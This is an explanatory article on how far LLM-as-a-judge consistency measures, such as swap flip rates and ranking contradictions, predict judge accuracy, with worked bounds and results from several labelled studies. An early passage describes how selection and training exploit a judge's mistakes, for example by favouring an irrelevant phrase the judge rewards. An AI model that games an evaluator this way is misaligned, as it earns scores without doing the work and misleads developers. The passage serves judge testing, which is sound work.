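For ordinary benchmarking, the average flip rate is usually the more useful figure. The chatbots in a benchmark don't normally choose their wording to suit the judge, so the relevant measure is how many verdicts typical variation affects. The average should give more weight to common variations. Changes that mostly cancel out, as Yorke's did between reruns, move the overall score by only about a point. A point can still matter on a crowded leaderboard, where three unchanged runs placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

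The worst-case rate matters when developers use a judge to train a model or select its outputs. Selection works like a search for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives its top score to any response that contains some irrelevant phrase, and 1% of a chatbot's responses contain it. With one response per question, about 1% of scores are wrong. If the developer generates 64 responses per question and keeps the judge's favourite, the chance that at least one of them contains the phrase is

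1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

So nearly half of the selected responses could owe their place to the phrase.

Training can make this worse, because whatever earned a high score becomes more common in the next round of responses. A fixed test set, such as Wu and colleagues' 28 transformations, covers only a small part of what a model might produce during training. People who want to manipulate a judge can likewise keep trying until something works.

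A developer can match the search to how the judge will be used. Someone who will use it to choose among 64 responses should test at least 64 versions of each item and focus on changes that raise the score, since selection favours those. If the judge is used in training, the number of attempts has no comparable limit, so the worst-case rate found beforehand, after removing false hits and random flips, is only a lower bound. The developer then has to keep testing the judge on the model's responses as the model changes.

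## Checking consistency scores against human labels

The search for flipped verdicts can show that a judge is unstable, but measuring how often it is right requires labels. When each pair has one correct answer, though, the flip rate alone puts limits on how accurate the judge can be.

### What a flip rate implies about accuracy

Suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders and must choose one of the two answers each time. Let r be the share of pairs on which it is right both times, w the share on which it is wrong both times, and d the share on which its choice flips, so r + w + d = 1.

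On a flipped pair, the judge has chosen each answer once, so exactly one of its two verdicts is right. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, is therefore

accuracy = r + d/2

Since r can be anything from 0 to 1 − d,

d/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

A judge that flips on 60% of pairs has an accuracy between 30% and 70%. If it flips on 10%, its accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. A high flip rate therefore limits how accurate a judge can be, while a low one rules out very little.

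What the flip rate leaves open is how often the judge is right when it is consistent. Call that share g, and let c = 1 − d be swap consistency. Then

accuracy = ½ + c(g − ½)

If two judges have the same g, and it is above 50%, the more consistent judge is more accurate. With g at 90%, a judge consistent on 95% of pairs has an accuracy of 88%, and one consistent on 60% has an accuracy of 74%. But the more consistent judge can be less accurate if its g is lower. If the first judge's g is only 70%, its accuracy drops to 69%, below the second judge's 74%.

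This derivation holds for any transformation that leaves the correct answer the same, not just an order swap, as long as there are only two possible verdicts. If the judge can declare ties or choose among several labels, it can change from one wrong verdict to another, so the floor falls to zero. The ceiling of 1 − d/2 still holds.

### How often stable verdicts are wrong

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* has the data to fill in the missing quantity for seven judges. Its researchers took exam and trivia questions with known answers and had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a flawed one with a single planted error. They made three versions of each pair (plain, polished, and with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length), which gave 6,276 pairs. The judges had to pick A or B, so the formulas above apply exactly. The last column adds half the flipped pairs to those the judge got right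 twice:

| Judge | Same answer in both orders | Right both times | Wrong both times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% | 94% |
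| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% | 97% |

GPT-4o-mini's consistency of 80.9% implies only that its accuracy was between about 10% and 90%. The human labels show that it gave the same wrong answer in both orders on a fifth of the pairs. Across the seven judges, between 50% and 70% of all wrong verdicts came from such pairs, where a swap test cannot detect the error.

Ranking these judges by swap consistency still gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, even though consistency was a poor guide to how accurate each judge is. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.95. The only reversal is between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracies are nearly equal.

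The stably wrong share also depends on the pairs being judged. The researchers built a harder set of 139 pairs by having Gemini 2.5 Pro add a small flaw to each correct answer and some true statements to each wrong one. On this set, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 76%, and it was right in both orders on 71% of pairs. By the formula, it flipped on about 10% and was stably wrong on about 19%, compared with 1.6% on the main set. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 71% to 51%, which is no better than guessing, but a tester tracking only consistency would have seen a drop from 81% to about 75%. Some labels on the harder set are probably debatable because both answers now have faults and merits, but so do the answers in most pairs that developers want judged.

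Models can also be consistently wrong when they answer questions themselves. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and reports, together with reworded, reordered and otherwise altered versions. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 for each question and kind of change, and counted 0.8 or more as high. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had high consistency. Inconsistent answers were still more likely to be wrong (34%, compared with 6% of consistent ones). Discarding the inconsistent answers, a tenth of the total, would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Comparing the two models would not have caught all the remaining errors, since both were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, about six times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

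Repeat agreement is even weaker evidence, because a judge can repeat a position bias as consistently as a sound judgment. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three labelled benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability they measured, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias and the third-lowest agreement with the labels on JudgeBench (kappa 0.289).

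Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same gap in two small judges that scored 300 short responses from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. The nine human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, but the correlation with their average score was only 0.275 for Llama-3-8B and slightly higher, at 0.340, for the less consistent Qwen2.5-7B.

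### Ranking judges without labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) makes the strongest case for using consistency instead of labels. It introduces SAGE, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and can declare a tie.

SAGE measures consistency in two ways. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the judge gives different results in the two orders, counting a tie in only one order as a difference. The second measure covers contradictory rankings, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. It is the smallest number of the judge's 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

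The two measures overlap more than their definitions suggest. No ranking can fit both verdicts on a flipped pair, so each flipped pair adds at least one change to the second measure. Gemini-2.5-Pro flipped on 7.2% of pairs in SAGE's easier set. With 15 pairs per question, those flips account for 15 × 0.072 = 1.08 changes per question. Its measured score was 1.09, so there were almost no contradictions beyond the flips. On the harder set, flips account for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes per question.

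To check SAGE against labels, the researchers ranked 13 models by instability, by contradictory rankings, and by error rate on two labelled benchmarks. These were the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the worse response is written to look appealing, and a set of 599 RewardBench 2 questions that SAGE also uses. Error rates on LLMBar had a rank correlation of 0.80 with instability and 0.79 with contradictory rankings. For RewardBench 2, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88. These figures are uncertain because there were only 13 models, and a rough 95% interval for the 0.80 runs from about 0.4 to 0.94. But a correlation of zero is very unlikely, so the more stable judges among these models tended to make fewer errors.

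The researchers also argue that the second measure gives a lower bound on a judge's errors, because verdicts that contradict one another can't all be right. This extends the d/2 floor on errors to whole rankings. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the harder set, this means at least 4.08 of every 30 verdicts, or 14%, were wrong. There is still no upper bound, so a developer can use the correlation to help choose between judges, but not to certify that the chosen one is good enough.

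### Easy pairs, hard pairs and human disagreement

The easier set has answers from six models of very different ability, from Llama-3.2-1B to Gemini-2.5-Pro. In the harder set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six answers, so the judge has to tell apart responses of similar quality. Instability averaged 15% on the easier set and 41% on the harder one. The table gives six of the 13 models and a group of human annotators:

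| Judge | Instability, easier set | Instability, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was more stable than GPT-5-Chat on both sets, but few developers would choose it as the better judge on that basis.

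The models rank differently on another kind of consistency. The researchers also had the models score each answer separately and checked whether the answer with the higher score won the direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat came first on this test, with 78% on the easier set, compared with 69% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 61% for Qwen3-4B. On the harder set, the 13 models' ranking on this test has a correlation of about −0.3 with their ranking by swap stability. SAGE reports agreement with labelled benchmarks only for its own two measures, and there is no reason to assume that this agreement extends to other measures.

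The human figures come from 20 graduate students who compared answers to 50 of the questions. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so that nobody could remember an earlier choice. The 33.2% therefore measures disagreement between people. The researchers conclude from it that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard, but two annotators with different, perfectly stable preferences would count as unstable. The comparable test for models would give one order to Gemini-2.5-Pro and the other to GPT-5-Chat.

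The disagreement still matters for anyone who uses such labels to check a judge. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, annotators never declare ties, and each finds the correct answer with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Setting this to 0.332 gives q ≈ 0.79, so even a perfect judge would match one annotator's labels on only about 79% of these pairs, and the majority vote of three annotators on about 89%. If the disagreement reflects taste, some pairs have no correct answer, and the accuracy bounds don't apply to them.

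### Flips on close and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that overall consistency is a misleading way to choose a judge because it counts every flip equally. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Each text i has a strength θ_i, and the probability that it beats text j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

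If the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger text should win 52.5% of the time, and two independent verdicts from a judge that follows the model perfectly will disagree about half the time. If the strengths differ by 3, the stronger text should win 95% of the time, and two such verdicts will disagree only 9% of the time.

A wrong verdict also distorts the estimated ranking more when the gap is larger. In the model, the log-probabilities of the two outcomes differ by |θ_i − θ_j|. With a gap of 0.1, a win for the weaker text is almost as likely as a win for the stronger one, so it barely affects the estimated ranking. With a gap of 3, a win for the weaker text is about 20 times less likely than a win for the stronger one, so it pulls the estimates strongly in the wrong direction.

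This argument treats flips as random, but the flips caused by position bias are not. Still, the *BayesJudge* model implies that position bias also flips verdicts mainly on close pairs. If the tester counts those flips as ties, the tester loses only information about texts of similar quality.

Brocai and Becker first tested the idea in a simulation with judges that all agreed with simulated human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in where their disagreements fell. The resulting ranking got worse as more of the disagreements fell on distant pairs. Agreement with human labels can therefore also fail to show whether a judge errs on close calls or on obvious ones.

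They then tested six real judges on two collections of school texts. In CLEAR, teachers had compared reading passages by how easy they were for students to understand. In ASAP 2.0, human raters had graded student essays from 1 to 6. Each judge compared pairs drawn from 200 texts per collection in both orders, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to its verdicts. In the CLEAR results below, close pairs are the quarter with the smallest gap in human ratings, and distant pairs are the quarter with the largest:

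| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Close pairs | Distant pairs | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Gemma-3-12B had the best ranking of the six and the second-lowest consistency. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini were about equally consistent, but mini's ranking was much better.

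Gemma-3-4B, the extreme case, flipped on 78% of pairs, always in favour of the first text, but still ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which flipped on 22%. On ASAP it was 34% consistent, and its rank correlation of 0.668 was again close to GPT-5.4-nano's 0.677. This is possible because a ranking pools many comparisons for each text. Most of Gemma-3-4B's comparisons ended as ties. The rest were mostly between texts of clearly different quality, and there were enough of them to place each text roughly, although the model could not sort the texts in the middle of the ranking.

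The judge's individual verdicts are less useful, because a developer who needs to know which of two particular passages is easier would get a tie about four times out of five.

How close two answers seem in quality also depends on the judge. Norman and colleagues measured how often 16 of their judges changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed best with the JudgeBench labels, changed their verdicts about 40% less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. One answer in each JudgeBench pair is objectively wrong, so a judge that can find the error can easily tell which answer is better.

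### How strong the evidence from 12 points is

Brocai and Becker measured how well each kind of consistency predicted ranking quality across 12 data points, one for each of the six judges on each of the two collections. Consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.897 with ranking quality. The correlation was 0.559 (not statistically significant) for consistency on all pairs and 0.245 for consistency on close pairs.

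Overall consistency could still be useful, because the 0.559 is imprecise. With 12 points, its rough 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 0.86, which includes the 0.80 that SAGE found with LLMBar. The reported p-value of 0.198 is corrected for testing five measures, and would be about 0.07 without the correction. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test has little power to detect moderate effects, but argue that a measure too weak to show up at this scale is too noisy for choosing a judge. That is reasonable advice for someone with six candidates.

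The 12 points also come from only six judges, each measured on both collections. Calculated separately for each collection from the published figures, the correlation for all pairs is about 0.4 on CLEAR and 0.8 on ASAP, while the correlation for distant pairs is about 0.8 on CLEAR and nearly 1 on ASAP. Consistency on distant pairs therefore had the higher correlation on both collections, though overall consistency also had a fairly high one on ASAP. Both results come from small models judging school texts, and nobody has repeated the comparison with frontier models or with chatbot answers.

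### Why both studies can be right

The results differ partly because the studies tried to predict different things. SAGE compared instability with error rates on individual pairs. A flipped pair always contains one error, so flips directly raise that rate. Brocai and Becker looked at whole rankings, where a flipped pair becomes a tie and has little effect on the ranking if the texts were close.

The studies also used different kinds of pairs. SAGE used its easier set for the comparison with LLMBar, because the answers within LLMBar's pairs also differ clearly in quality. The answers in the easier set came from models of very unequal ability, so many of its pairs must be distant ones. SAGE's 0.80 may therefore be more comparable to Brocai and Becker's 0.897 for distant pairs than to their 0.559 for all pairs.

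The remaining explanation, which neither study tested, is that more capable models may be both more stable and more accurate because they understand the answers better. Stability would then be only a sign of capability. SAGE's 13 models ranged from small open models to Gemini-2.5-Pro, so almost any test on which more capable models score higher would have ranked them in roughly the right order. If capability drives the correlation, it should be weaker among judges of similar ability, which are the ones developers more often have to choose between. SANE's agreement with human-label rankings may have the same explanation.

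Figures from the other labelled studies fit this interpretation. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, judges that were more often right in both orders were also better at spotting false claims (rank correlation of 0.93 across seven judges) and harder to fool with padding (0.96). All three skills seem to reflect general ability.

Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 21 judges. They measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. Ranking the judges by low bias predicts their kappa moderately well on JudgeBench (correlation 0.61) but hardly at all on MT-Bench (0.15). A likely reason is that JudgeBench separates strong judges from weak ones, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88, while all 21 fall between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench. If position bias mattered mainly through the errors it causes, it should predict kappa well on MT-Bench, where those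 errors occur. Yet GPT-5.4-mini had one of the smallest position biases and the lowest kappa on MT-Bench. However, this measure of bias misses flips that cancel out.

Even if consistency indicates general ability, it can mislead a developer who needs a judge with a particular skill. One type of planted error in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* was leaving out an essential qualification, such as a group of patients for whom a treatment is unsafe. Judges that were more often right in both orders tended to do worse on pairs with this error (a correlation of −0.82). GPT-4o-mini, the least consistent judge, chose correctly in 95% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent, in 86%. Removing a qualification usually makes an answer shorter, and the three judges that padding misled most did well on these pairs. They may have been right because they prefer longer answers.

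### Which pairs to label

Brocai and Becker used human ratings to find the distant pairs for their better predictor, which limits its practical use. Without labels, a tester can approximate such pairs by matching answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one, as SAGE's easier set does, or by inserting a serious error into one of two good answers. A judge that often flips on these pairs is probably not worth testing against human labels.

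For the remaining judges, if each pair has one correct answer and the judge can't declare ties, flipped pairs contribute exactly half their share to accuracy, whatever the labels are. The only unknown in the accuracy formula is then g, the share of consistent verdicts that are right, so the tester needs to label only consistent pairs.

Given GPT-4o-mini's results in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, labeling 100 consistent pairs would estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Labeling 100 pairs drawn from the whole set would give a standard error of about 4 points, because about 19 of the labels would go to flipped pairs. Labeling only consistent pairs therefore takes about a quarter fewer labels for the same precision. The saving is larger for judges that flip more often.
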